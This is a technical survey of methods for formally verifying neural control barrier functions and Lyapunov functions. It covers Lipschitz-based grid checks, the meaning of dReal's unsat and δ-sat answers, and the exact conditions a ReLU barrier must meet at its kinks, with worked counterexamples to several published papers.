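| System | Covering radius | Stated L | L × radius | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.00016 | 2.4 | 0.000384 | 0.00042 |
| Mobile robot | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04002 |

A square grid with the pendulum's radius needs about 24 million points in the sup norm and twice as many in the Euclidean norm, even though the system has only two state variables.

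The paper's formula for its Lipschitz constants also omits a term. It adds L_h, the noise term and a single product, L_∇h L_x, where L_x is a constant for the dynamics that the reported numbers imply is 1. The derivation above gives two products, L_∇h M_F and L_h L_F. The robot drives at speed 1 and turns at a rate u, so M_F = √(1 + u²) and L_F = 1. The paper's values for the network, with half its bound for the noise term (as in the inequality), then give L = 3 + √(1 + u²). The margin allows L to be at most 4.002, which requires |u| to be below about 0.06. But the robot avoids obstacles by turning, and the paper leaves limits on the input to future work. The inequality may still be true, because the network's actual constants may be below the imposed limits, but the published numbers are not enough to prove it. In the pendulum example, the margin is large enough for the full formula with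 torques up to about 300 newton-metres, more than three times the maximum torque from gravity.

A second gap is that the paper accepts the matrix inequalities when a weighted sum of log-determinants is nonnegative, which does not rule out negative eigenvalues. For example, the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with both diagonal entries equal to −1 has two negative eigenvalues, but it passes because its determinant is 1 and its log-determinant is 0. Computing the eigenvalues once after training would close this gap.

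Even a perfect check would leave the most serious problem, which is that the inequality does not imply the safety claim. Tayal and colleagues define safety to mean that the state never leaves C, and in both examples random noise acts on every state variable. Consider a state on a line that moves at an average speed of 1 with noise of strength 0.1, and let h = x. With α(h) = h, the left side of their inequality is 1 + x, which is at least 1 on C. But if the state starts at x = 0, after 0.0001 time units x has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so the state is outside C with a probability of about 46%. The inequality limits how fast the expected value of h can fall, which is useful but much weaker than forward invariance.

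A follow-up, *Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), adds a verifier that searches for counterexamples during training, which relaxes the need for dense samples and a single hidden layer. The verifier does not fix the inference from the inequality to the claim that the state never leaves C.

### Networks with a built-in constant

A network's architecture can also bound its Lipschitz constant for every setting of the weights, which leaves no matrix inequality to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. One way to build such a layer is to divide the weight matrix by its norm. Scaling the network's input and output then sets the bound for the whole network to any chosen value.

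The networks of Wei and colleagues represent Lyapunov functions V, which prove stability, but the method also applies to barrier functions. If V decreases wherever V = c, the set where V ≤ c is forward invariant, and h = c − V is a barrier function for it. Wei and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive number, so capping the Lipschitz constant excludes no system in principle. As with any grid check, scaling V down also shrinks the margin, so a small built-in constant does not by itself reduce the number of grid points.

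Wei and colleagues need fewer grid points because they bound the second and third derivatives of their networks, which lets them use Taylor's theorem in place of a single worst-case slope. They need the third derivative because the Lie derivative already contains a first derivative, and a second-order expansion differentiates it twice more. Suppose that in the earlier six-dimensional example the gradient of q is at most 1 at every grid point and M = 20. The condition becomes r + 10r² ≤ 0.1, so r can be 0.062 instead of 0.01, and the grid shrinks from 10¹² points to about 24 million.

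They combine these bounds with a branch-and-bound search, which splits only the regions that are still undecided, and test the method on six systems, including a cartpole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm. Such a search can stop once the worst value of a condition is known to within a prescribed accuracy δ. This proves that the condition holds at every state if the guaranteed lower bound on q is nonnegative. If only the smallest value found is nonnegative, q may still be as low as −δ somewhere, and the candidate may be invalid.

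## What dReal's two answers prove

Unlike a grid check, the solver dReal doesn't need anyone to supply and justify a Lipschitz constant. It takes a formula that describes a counterexample, with the network written out as an expression, and searches a whole region for a state that satisfies it, computing its own bounds. The formula can include polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and smooth activation functions such as tanh. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and dReal returns either unsat or δ-sat. Most work on barrier functions certifies a candidate when dReal returns unsat, which is a full proof. Some work instead certifies a candidate when dReal returns δ-sat, but that guarantee is much weaker and can be empty.

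### How the search works

dReal uses interval constraint propagation. It encloses each variable in an interval, so that it handles a whole box of states at once, and computes a range that contains every value a function takes on the box. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, give the example x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, then x − y² is between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero. The solver can therefore cut the interval for y down to [0, 2] without losing a solution. This step is known as pruning.

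The search starts with one box that covers the whole region and repeats four steps:

1. Take a box and prune it with each constraint until none of them shrinks it further.
2. If nothing remains, discard the box.
3. If something remains and is still large, split it in two and search both halves.
4. If something remains and is smaller than a set size, stop and return δ-sat.

If every box ends up empty, the solver returns unsat.

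The proof that an unsat answer is correct requires only that pruning never removes a solution. If a solution existed, some box would still contain it, so the boxes could not all be empty. The proof does not depend on δ or the smallest box size.

For δ-sat, Gao and colleagues choose the smallest box size so that every function in the formula varies by less than δ across such a box, and conclude that every state in a surviving box satisfies the constraints to within δ. Their proof has a gap because they require the range computed for a function over a box to contain the true values but not to be close to them. If the computed range were always −1,000 to 1,000, the solver would never discard a box, and it would return δ-sat even for x² + 1 = 0. Ordinary interval arithmetic avoids this because its ranges tighten as the boxes shrink. A later version of the algorithm, in *Delta-Decision Procedures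 for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018), keeps splitting boxes until the computed range itself is narrow enough. A loose range can cause a wrong δ-sat but never a wrong unsat.

*δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) shows that the general problem is undecidable without both a bounded region and the tolerance δ. With both, it is NP-complete for formulas built from addition, multiplication, exponentials and sines. The solver always finishes, but its running time may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

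### Unsat settles the claim and δ-sat leaves it open

The δ-weakening of a formula replaces each constraint t ≥ 0 or t > 0 by t ≥ −δ, and each equation t = 0 by |t| ≤ δ. Any state that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weakened one. The two answers mean the following:

- unsat: no state satisfies the original formula.
- δ-sat: some state satisfies the weakened formula.

Both statements can be true at once, and the solver may then return either answer.

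Suppose we want to prove that x² ≥ 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, so we use dReal to search for a state where x² < 0. No such state exists, so unsat would be correct. But δ-sat would also be correct, because x = 0 satisfies the weakened query, x² ≤ δ. Gao and colleagues suggest trying a smaller δ after a δ-sat answer, but x = 0 satisfies the weakened query for every δ, so dReal may never prove the claim even though it is true.

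For the false claim that x² − 0.0001 ≥ 0 on the same interval, the query asks for a state where x² − 0.0001 < 0, and x = 0 is one. Pruning never removes it, so the solver cannot return unsat, whatever δ is. This holds even when δ = 0.001, which is ten times the size of the violation.

In general, let q ≥ 0 be the condition to prove, so that the query asks for q < 0. The possible answers depend on the lowest value of q in the region:

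| Lowest value of q | Is the claim true? | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above δ | Yes | unsat |
| From 0 to δ | Yes | unsat or δ-sat |
| Below 0 | No | δ-sat |

When we check a finished candidate by searching for counterexamples, δ makes the check incomplete but not unsound. The toy network that Edwards and colleagues use to illustrate solvers has a minimum of about 0.18 for x ≥ 0. If we search x from 0 to 5 for a negative value, dReal must return unsat when δ is 0.1 but may return δ-sat when δ is 0.2.

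Gao and colleagues defend this loss of completeness by arguing that we can hardly regard a system as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This argument is reasonable when the formula describes only the system's own motion, but less convincing for barrier functions, where the formula also describes a trained candidate. For example, if ẋ = 0, every set is forward invariant, but the non-strict boundary condition holds without any margin, so dReal may return δ-sat for every candidate.

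The value of δ also means little unless we know the scale of h. Multiplying h by 1,000 multiplies its Lie derivative by 1,000 too, which has the same effect on these constraints as dividing δ by 1,000. A reported precision of 10⁻⁶ therefore doesn't mean the same thing for two networks whose outputs differ in scale.

### What the tolerance does to the boundary test

The query for the strict boundary test is satisfied by any state where h = 0 and the Lie derivative is at most zero. The weakened query requires only |h| ≤ δ and a Lie derivative of at most δ. A δ-sat answer may therefore come from a state slightly off the boundary, where the test does not apply. dReal is certain to return unsat only if the Lie derivative exceeds δ throughout the band |h| ≤ δ.

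The same looseness happens to repair a flaw in the non-strict test. An exact solver accepts the cubic example, h = −x³ with ẋ = 1, although the state leaves C. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues describe works with closed intervals, so in practice it searches for a Lie derivative that is negative or zero. The Lie derivative is zero at x = 0, so pruning has to keep that state, and the algorithm returns δ-sat. When this algorithm returns unsat, it proves the strict test even if the user wrote the non-strict one.

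### When δ-sat is the answer that counts as success

So far the candidate has been fixed. Kong and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the solver must also find the candidate by determining whether parameters p exist such that a set of conditions holds for all states x. In this exists-forall problem, unsat now means that no suitable parameters exist, while δ-sat signals success and comes with values for p.

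The tolerance can now make the check unsound, because the formula encodes the conditions themselves and not their violation. Weakening the formula lets a bad candidate pass more easily. A δ-sat answer proves only that some p satisfies every condition to within δ.

Suppose ẋ = 0.0005 and h = −px, and we want a p between 1 and 2 that makes the Lie derivative of h nonnegative for all x from −1 to 1. The Lie derivative is −0.0005p, so no such p exists. But with δ = 0.001, the weakened condition is −0.0005p ≥ −0.001, which every p in the range satisfies, so the solver may return δ-sat with p = 1. The set C for h = −x is x ≤ 0, and a state that starts at 0 leaves it immediately.

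The boundary test is even worse. At every state, the original test requires that h(x) > 0, h(x) < 0, or the Lie derivative is nonnegative. The weakened test requires that h(x) ≥ −δ, h(x) ≤ δ, or the Lie derivative is at least −δ. Every real number satisfies at least one of the first two inequalities, so every function h passes the weakened test for every system. For example, h = −x would still pass if ẋ were 1,000 instead of 0.0005.

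Kong and colleagues' numerical experiments include a small, harmless case of the same effect. They used their solver to minimise standard test functions with δ = 0.0001. For one function, whose true minimum is −0.35230, the solver returned −0.35239. The function never takes that value, but the error is smaller than δ.

Inside the algorithm, a second search looks for counterexamples to the current parameters, meaning states that violate a condition by at least ε. The search runs with its own tolerance δ′, where δ′ < ε < δ. If it returns δ′-sat, the violation is real, because ε is larger than δ′. If it returns unsat, the conditions hold to within ε. The algorithm is therefore correct for the weakened formula, but an unsat from this search does not prove the original conditions, because the query excludes violations smaller than ε.

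A simple remedy is to treat the result as an ordinary candidate by fixing p at the value the solver found and searching separately for any counterexample, however small. For h = −x in the example above, that search cannot return unsat.

### Conditions with a margin, and regions left out

Another remedy is to check a stronger condition than the theorem needs. If the formula requires q ≥ ε, with ε greater than δ, then δ-sat proves that q ≥ ε − δ, which is positive. For the boundary test, we can require the Lie derivative to be at least ε wherever |h| ≤ ε. The δ-weakened condition still requires the derivative to be at least ε − δ wherever |h| < ε − δ, a band that includes the boundary. In 2019 Gao and others proposed ε-barrier functions, whose definition includes this kind of slack.

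*Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) sets out the theory behind this choice. Besides weakening a formula, one can strengthen it by replacing t ≥ 0 with t ≥ δ. An algorithm can then decide either that the original formula is true or that the strengthened version is false. Gao recommends the strengthened form for finding parameters. An answer of "true" then applies to the original formula, though the algorithm may reject valid candidates that satisfy it with too little margin.

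Two examples from Kong and colleagues show why a margin matters. Both involve quadratic Lyapunov functions and use δ = 0.05. For a damped pendulum, the formula requires the function to be above 0.5 and its rate of change to be below −0.5. Weakening by δ moves these limits to 0.45 and −0.45, so a δ-sat answer still guarantees the signs. For a damped Mathieu system, an oscillator whose stiffness varies with time, the formula requires only that the function be above zero and its rate of change below zero. A δ-sat answer therefore allows the function to be as low as −0.05 and its rate of change as high as 0.05.

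The function they report for the oscillator is

V = 90.2849x₁² + 54.6950x₁x₂ + 50.5376x₂².

A direct calculation shows that V decreases at every nonzero state for the times the formula covers, from t = 0.1 to t = 1. The missing margin therefore caused no error in this case, but the formula leaves out later times when V increases at some states. This happens when sin t exceeds about 0.96, first at about t = 1.29. At t = π/2, for example, V increases at (0.4, −0.76). V is therefore not a Lyapunov function for the system over all time, even though the search covered every state in its range.

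Both formulas must also exclude a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin, because a Lyapunov function and its rate of change are both zero at the equilibrium, so no margin is possible there. Weakening the formula with a tolerance of 0.05 changes the exemption from x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.01 to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.06. The radius of the exempt disc grows from 0.1 to about 0.24, and the outer limit of the region shrinks from 1 to about 0.97. Limits that enter as bounds on the variables do not change, because Gao's definition does not weaken them.

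A hole of this sort prevents a proof that the pendulum comes to rest, but it need not matter for a barrier function. The function Kong and colleagues found for the pendulum is

V = 35.6870x₁² + 40.6843x₁x₂ + 84.3906x₂².

If h = c − V with c between 5.6 and 26.8, the boundary V = c lies entirely within the ring that the weakened formula still covers, and h increases along trajectories at every point of that boundary. The set V ≤ c is therefore forward invariant, whatever happens near the origin. If the excluded region around the origin touched the boundary, the guarantee would fail.

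### Zhao and colleagues and the solver iSAT3

Much of the early work on neural barrier functions used other solvers, and all of the checks described below look for counterexamples to a finished candidate. In 2020 Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, presented what they believed to be the first use of neural networks as barrier functions for continuous systems. They built their networks from a smooth relative of ReLU called Bent-ReLU,

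y = x/2 + √(x²/4 + 0.0001).

For an input x, Bent-ReLU outputs the only positive number y for which y(y − x) = 0.0001. A Bent-ReLU network is therefore equivalent to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which the algebra systems Redlog and Mathematica can analyse exactly, without any δ. In their second method, Zhao and colleagues approximate the activation function with straight segments and pass the result to iSAT3, a solver that, like dReal, uses interval constraint propagation.

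In their follow-up, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2021), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues trained a controller with five hidden units and a barrier function with ten. They then used iSAT3 to search for a violation of the strict boundary test or of the sign conditions, and counted "unsatisfiable" as success. The straight segments that approximate the activation function come with intervals that bound their error. If those intervals are right, the approximation can only add false counterexamples, so an unsatisfiable result also holds for the original activation function.

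Zhao and colleagues' first network for a car that has to follow a straight path had zero training loss but failed verification. It passed after they retrained it to satisfy the Lie derivative condition with a margin of 0.01. A larger Lie derivative did not always help, because in a fast-moving system it can be large even when the motion runs almost along the boundary. A small error in the gradient's direction can then change the derivative's sign. They therefore added a penalty based on the angle between the gradient and the motion, which does not depend on speed.

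Their definition of safety does not cover trajectories that become unsafe only after leaving the searched region. This exception makes no difference in their five examples. In all five, the unsafe set lies between the safe states and the edge of the region on every side, so a trajectory cannot leave without passing through the unsafe set.

### Peruffo and colleagues

In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) used dReal in a loop that alternates between training and verification. They checked four systems with dReal at δ = 10⁻⁶ and four with Z3, which solves polynomial formulas exactly. The loop ends when the solver returns unsat. A false counterexample from dReal does no harm, because it only becomes another training state.

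When the boundary search timed out, they searched the wider band |h| < 0.05 for a state where h decreases. This is also sound. The wider search includes every counterexample to the original condition, so if it returns unsat, there are none.

The stated justification for the method is that a solver "never fails to assert the absence of solutions". Taken literally, this is completeness, which dReal lacks, as the example of x² ≥ 0 shows. The method actually requires that the solver never assert the absence of solutions when one exists, and dReal's algorithm meets that requirement.

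More seriously, they use the non-strict boundary test without requiring a nonzero gradient. Their networks can have cubic activation functions, so a single unit can represent h = −x³. For the four systems they checked with dReal, the closed intervals in the published algorithm fix this problem, provided that the program treats strict inequalities the same way. Z3 is exact and would accept the cubic example. Of the four systems they checked with Z3, three have barrier functions that are linear in the state, so their gradients are constant and cannot be zero. The fourth, a hybrid system that switches between two laws of motion, has a quadratic barrier function, and someone would still need to confirm that its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

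The region limits several of their guarantees further. Their theorem covers only trajectories that stay inside the region searched. One of their systems is

ẋ = y + 2xy, ẏ = −x + 2x² − y²

on the square where x and y lie between −2 and 2. The point (1, 2) belongs to the initial set, and a trajectory that starts there crosses the edge x = 2 within 0.2 time units. The theorem says nothing about what it does afterwards.

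The problem is more extreme in the eight-dimensional system, where the printed region is a ball of radius 4 around the origin and the unsafe set is centred at (−2, …, −2), about 5.7 from the origin. With these values, the unsafe set lies wholly outside the region, so a trajectory that stays inside the region cannot enter it, with or without a barrier function. The trajectory that starts at the centre of the initial set also leaves the ball after about 0.0003 time units, because its last coordinate falls at a rate of about 14,400. The unsafe set of the six-dimensional system lies outside its region too. The unsat answers may be correct, but for these two systems the safety theorem adds nothing to what already follows from the positions of the sets.

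The comparison with an older method gives a good reason to check candidates with a solver. SOSTOOLS, which finds polynomial barrier functions by numerical optimisation, produced candidates for five of the eight systems. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another and ran out of time on the other three.

### Fossil

The tool Fossil grew out of this work. Its first version found Lyapunov and barrier functions for continuous-time systems. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) added discrete-time systems, several other kinds of certificate and the joint training of controllers and certificates. Users can choose Z3, dReal or CVC5 as the solver. With each of them, Fossil again accepts a certificate only when the solver returns unsat.

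Edwards and colleagues call Fossil sound because of its solver. This is right for dReal, since the solver checks a fixed candidate by refutation and δ can only cause rejections. The tool paper leaves the exact conditions to the accompanying theory, which uses the strict boundary test for barrier functions, so an unsat answer avoids the gradient problem in the work of Peruffo and colleagues. Fossil and exists-forall synthesis both search for a function, but in Fossil ordinary training proposes the parameters and the solver only tries to refute them.

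Edwards and colleagues built their 2025 framework on Fossil, and the framework's proofs hold for a network with rounded coefficients. Peruffo and colleagues don't mention rounding a network's weights, and neither does the 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. A user who wants the guarantee should deploy exactly the network the solver checked.

### What makes a network hard to check

dReal took at most 0.04 seconds in total to check the candidates of Peruffo and colleagues for each of the four systems, all with two or three state variables. Most of the networks had a single layer of ten units or three layers of ten. The two exists-forall searches of Kong and colleagues took 44 and 27 seconds, with only three unknown coefficients each.

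Peruffo and colleagues found that verification became harder as they added layers or raised the degree of the activation functions, so they alternated linear and polynomial layers to keep the degree low.

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. If x lies between 0 and 1, the computed range for x − x is −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0. Every unit in the first layer of a network uses the same inputs, and the Lie derivative uses them again. The computed ranges therefore become much too wide, so dReal has to split the region into very small boxes before it can discard any.

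More state variables add to the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues used barrier functions with ten units in all their examples. The solver iSAT3 took 5 to 15 seconds for the three systems with two state variables, but 22 and 101 minutes for the two systems with three. The systems also differ in their equations, so the number of variables may not explain the whole increase.

An unsat answer is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. In 2014 Gao described dReal as producing logical proofs of its answers that a separate program could check, which would let a reader accept an unsat answer without trusting the solver's code. Peruffo and colleagues publish the barrier functions' run times and plots but no such proofs, so their four dReal results depend on the solver having no bug that discards a real counterexample.

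## The condition a ReLU barrier must meet at its kinks

A correct unsat answer proves nothing about boundary states where the test is undefined. For a ReLU network, these states are the kinks, because h has a constant gradient on each linear piece but no gradient where pieces meet. The kinks have zero volume, so the test is defined at almost every boundary state, but a candidate can pass at all of those states and still fail at a single kink.

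### A candidate that fails only at corners

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with the system

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

and the candidate h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. The state must stay within a disc of radius 3, and the input u has no limits. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), a network with four ReLU units represents h exactly. The set C, where h ≥ 0, is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), well inside the disc.

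The gradient exists along each edge of the diamond, and its first entry is 1 or −1. The input acts on x₁, so a large enough input with the right sign makes the Lie derivative nonnegative. Every boundary state except the corners therefore passes.

At the top corner, (0, 1), the velocity is (u, 5). The two neighbouring pieces give different conditions:

- On the right the gradient is (−1, −1), so the Lie derivative is −u − 5, which requires u ≤ −5.
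- On the left the gradient is (1, −1), so the Lie derivative is u − 5, which requires u ≥ 5.

No input satisfies both. The state leaves C whatever u is, because x₂ is rising at a rate of 5 and no state in C has x₂ above 1.

Every trajectory that starts in C with x₂ above 1/5 eventually leaves C, not just those that start at the corner, because x₂ rises for every input while the state is in that part of C. By symmetry, every trajectory that starts in C with x₂ below −1/5 also leaves. Together these two parts make up 64% of the diamond. On the upper right edge, an input that passes the test pushes the state left while x₂ keeps rising, which drives the state towards the corner. Randomly sampled boundary states would almost certainly miss the corners.

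Other kinks are harmless. At the right-hand corner, (1, 0), the two pieces require u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −2, so u = −2 satisfies both.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network for this system and report that it passed their verification. They describe one kink on its boundary, at (−0.19, 2.91), where four pieces meet. The coefficient of u in the Lie derivative is negative on all four, so a sufficiently negative input satisfies every inequality.

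But this candidate cannot be valid for the system as printed. From that state, x₂ rises at a rate of at least 13.8 while the trajectory stays in the disc, so the trajectory leaves the disc within 0.007 time units for any input. Like the diamond, the candidate must fail at the topmost state of its set, because x₂ is still rising there. Either the verification missed that state, or the paper misprints the system or the coordinates. The paper's simulation starts at (0, 0.1), far from the top.

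### Tangent cones

Without a gradient, we need another way to decide which velocities take the state out of C. Two versions of the tangent cone are relevant here, each defined at a boundary state x as a set of velocities that keep the state in C to first order.

The Bouligand cone contains a velocity v if moving from x along v can keep the distance to C negligible compared with the time t. In symbols,

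lim inf (distance from x + tv to C)/t = 0 as t falls to zero.

Where the boundary is smooth and the gradient is nonzero, the tangent cone is the set of velocities with ∇h(x)·v ≥ 0, which gives the usual boundary test. At the top of the diamond, it is the downward wedge v₂ ≤ −|v₁|, which contains no velocity of the form (u, 5).

The Clarke cone is stricter because v must also work from all states of C near x. The two cones agree for a convex set such as the diamond but can differ at a corner that points into the set. Let h = |x₁| − x₂, so C is the region on or below the V-shaped graph of x₂ = |x₁|. At the origin, the velocity (1, 0) is in the Bouligand cone because the states to the right of the origin are in C. It is not in the Clarke cone, because a step to the right from the left arm of the V leaves C. The Clarke cone at the origin contains only velocities with v₂ ≤ −|v₁|.

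Ren and colleagues quote a generalisation of Nagumo's theorem that covers both the Bouligand and Clarke cones. For ẋ = f(x) with f locally Lipschitz, a closed set C is forward invariant exactly when f(x) is in the Bouligand cone at every boundary state. The same is true of the Clarke cone.

Checking every boundary state with the Clarke cone gives the same result as checking with the Bouligand cone, even though the Clarke cone can be smaller at a corner. If f(x) is outside the Clarke cone at a corner, then by continuity the motion fails the Bouligand test at some boundary state nearby. In the V-shaped example, constant motion with velocity (1, 0) passes the Bouligand test at the origin but fails it at (−1, 1).

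### Two exact conditions for ReLU networks

Zhang and colleagues apply the Bouligand cone to systems with inputs. (Their main text calls it the Clarke cone, but their proof uses Bouligand's definition.) At each boundary state x, there must be a piece containing x and an allowed input u for which the velocity v = f(x) + g(x)u has two properties:

- w·v ≥ 0, where w is the gradient of h on that piece.
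- v does not point out of that piece.

Checking the second property involves each ReLU unit whose input is exactly zero at x. That input must not decrease if the unit is active on the chosen piece, and must not increase if the unit is inactive there. At the top of the diamond, staying in the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, while its gradient requires u ≤ −5. The left-hand piece requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No u satisfies both requirements for either piece, so the condition correctly rejects the candidate.

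Ren and colleagues use the Clarke cone for systems of the form ẋ = f(x), where any controller is already part of f. Their condition is that for each piece i that carries boundary,

wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in the piece, including its edges.

A piece carries boundary if the boundary passes through its interior or runs along one of its flat faces. In two dimensions, a piece that touches the boundary at only one point does not carry boundary. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the boundary of C and that C has no isolated points or other parts without an interior.

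This condition needs no separate treatment of kinks, because a kink belongs to several pieces and the inequality for each piece applies there. Together, these inequalities describe the Clarke cone. If three kinks cross at a boundary state, up to eight pieces meet, giving at most eight inequalities to check. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues goes through every combination of pieces that share a boundary state, which in this case could be as many as 2⁸ − 1 = 255. Many of these combinations are redundant, because the eight pieces have at most 27 distinct intersections.

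In general, when m pieces meet at a boundary state, there are 2^m − 1 combinations but at most m inequalities. Ren and colleagues write that there are "fewer than" m inequalities, which is slightly too strong. At the top of the diamond, both pieces contain part of the boundary, so the number of inequalities equals m.

### The dispute over the step function

The derivative of a ReLU unit is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and does not exist at zero. Some researchers treat this derivative as a step function. Ren and colleagues object that this "lacks mathematical rigor" as a way to verify forward invariance. They name two papers that bound the possible values of the Lie derivative over a region: *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (2022), by Qingye Zhao and others, and *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds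 Propagation* (2024), by Hu, Yang and colleagues. Qingye Zhao's group is different from the Zhao and colleagues who used iSAT3.

Ren and colleagues correctly note in their appendix that the smooth theorem requires a continuous gradient, and a step function is discontinuous. The theorem therefore cannot justify the methods. But this doesn't show that the methods accept false candidates, and the appendix gives no example in which they do.

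Whether they can do so depends on how they treat the derivative at zero. Choosing a single value can be unsound. Let

h(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which equals x. If a program sets the ReLU derivative at zero to 0, it computes a gradient of 0 at x = 0. The non-strict boundary test then passes even for ẋ = −1, although a state that starts at 0 immediately leaves C.

A method that allows the ReLU derivative at zero to be either 0 or 1 is sound when the controller is fixed. None of these papers gives the following argument, which relies only on the theorem of Ren and colleagues. On each piece next to a kink, every unit is either active or inactive, so the piece's gradient comes from setting each derivative that is undecided at the kink to 0 or 1. A method that proves the Lie derivative is nonnegative for all such choices has therefore proved the required inequality for every piece that contains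 part of the boundary, which is the Clarke condition. Allowing all values between 0 and 1, as Hu and colleagues do, only makes the check stricter.

Such a method can reject valid candidates, because it also covers pieces that the exact condition leaves out. Consider

h = −x₂ + 10 max(0, −x₂ − |x₁|)

with the constant velocity (1, 0). C is the set x₂ ≤ 0, and x₂ never changes, so C is forward invariant. One piece below the origin has gradient (−10, −11), which gives a Lie derivative of −10. This piece touches the boundary only at the origin, so the exact condition ignores it, but a method that covers every gradient rejects the candidate.

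We can even drop the assumption that h is zero only on the boundary. Suppose the inequality holds wherever h = 0, for every piece containing the state, and suppose a trajectory has just left C. The argument then has three steps:

1. The current state lies in a piece that also contains the exit point. Within this polyhedral piece, the distance to the nearest state with h = 0 is at most a constant times |h|.
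2. At that nearest state, the Lie derivative for this piece is nonnegative. Because f is locally Lipschitz, h can fall at the current state at a rate of at most c|h|, for some constant c.
3. A quantity that starts at zero and falls no faster than this can never become negative, so the trajectory cannot have left C.

So for a fixed controller, the methods lacked a suitable theorem, but this did not make their guarantees false. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2022 paper verifies a nominal controller, one chosen in advance. It uses mixed-integer programming, which represents each unit's state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. Such programs do not use strict inequalities, so the usual encoding allows both values when a unit's input is exactly zero. If the paper uses that encoding, the argument above applies to it.

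### When each piece may have its own input

The objection is stronger when the controller is not fixed. Hu and colleagues aim to prove that at each boundary state some allowed input satisfies the inequality. They cite the smooth theorem to conclude that C is forward invariant. To check the inequality, they cover the boundary with boxes, choose one input for each box, and bound the gradient over the box.

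If a kink runs through a box's interior, the input chosen for that box must satisfy the inequality for the gradients on both sides. This is sufficient because Zhang and colleagues show that their condition holds at a state whenever one input satisfies the inequality for every piece there. This argument can fail when the kink lies along an edge shared by two boxes, because each box may use a different input.

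The worked example of Hu and colleagues includes a split of this sort. With the sign converted, their candidate is

h = 0.05 − max(0, √2x₁ + x₂) − max(0, √2x₁ − x₂),

for the system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u. They split a box along x₂ = 0 and choose u = 1 for the lower half and u = −1 for the upper half. In each half they treat one unit as inactive, although its input is exactly zero at the origin. This is harmless because h equals 0.05 along the whole shared edge, so the boundary does not pass through it.

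The same steps would accept the diamond, a case that Hu and colleagues do not consider. Let the input range from −6 to 6, and take two boxes that meet at x₁ = 0, each 0.1 wide, with x₂ between 0.9 and 1:

| Box | Gradient used | Input | Lie derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0 to 0.1 | (−1, −1) | −6 | 6 − 5x₂, at least 1 |
| x₁ from −0.1 to 0 | (1, −1) | 6 | 6 + 2x₁ − 5x₂, at least 0.8 |

Both boxes pass, and so do the other boxes along the boundary on a grid with this spacing. The check would therefore certify a set that no controller can keep the state in. The reasoning does have a gap, although Ren and colleagues do not identify it in their objection.

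The error requires a box edge to line up with a kink. This happens for the diamond on any symmetric region with an even number of grid cells per axis, and Hu and colleagues use 20 by default. The kinks of a trained network rarely line up with the grid, so the error is much less likely for trained networks. A verifier can rule it out by treating a unit as undecided whenever the unit's input reaches zero anywhere in the box, including the edges. A single control input would then have to work for both sides of the diamond's corner, and the check would fail.

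Requiring one input for all neighbouring pieces rejects some candidates that are valid if the controller may be discontinuous. The earlier function h = |x₁| − x₂ is an example when ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = 0.5 and u is between −1 and 1. At the origin, the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0.5 and the left-hand piece requires u ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies both, yet the state stays in C if the controller uses u = 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 and u = −1 when x₁ < 0.

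This works because each input moves the state off the kink into the piece whose inequality that input satisfies. At the top of the diamond, the inputs instead push the state across the kink into the piece whose inequality they violate. Zhang and colleagues' condition distinguishes the two cases by requiring that the velocity not point out of the chosen piece.

However, no locally Lipschitz controller keeps the state in this V-shaped set. For such a controller, the theorem of Ren and colleagues requires both inequalities to hold at the origin. The candidate is therefore valid only if the controller is allowed to be discontinuous.

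Zhang and colleagues state their result for any control policy, but it can fail when the policy is discontinuous. Suppose ẋ = u, C is the set x ≤ 0, and the controller outputs 0 when x ≤ 0 and 1 when x > 0. At x = 0 the velocity is zero, so it is in the tangent cone. But the trajectory x = t starts in C, leaves immediately, and satisfies the equation at every time t > 0. The usual proof rules this out by assuming that each starting state has only one trajectory, but that assumption can fail when the controller has a jump.

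### A safe input and a safe controller

Even without such jumps, a given controller may fail to choose a safe input when one exists. Zhang and colleagues trained a candidate barrier with 32 hidden units for a vehicle that moves at constant speed and must avoid a tree trunk. The vehicle's state is its two position coordinates and its heading, and the input u is its rate of turn.

In the first check, which used a nominal controller, dReal rejected the candidate at the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where h is 0.0033. The Lie derivative there is −1.30 under the nominal controller but 0.0095 if the vehicle does not turn. By the paper's formula, the nominal controller's turn rate u is about 1.41, so each unit of u lowers the Lie derivative by about 0.93. Any u up to about 0.01 therefore keeps the Lie derivative nonnegative.

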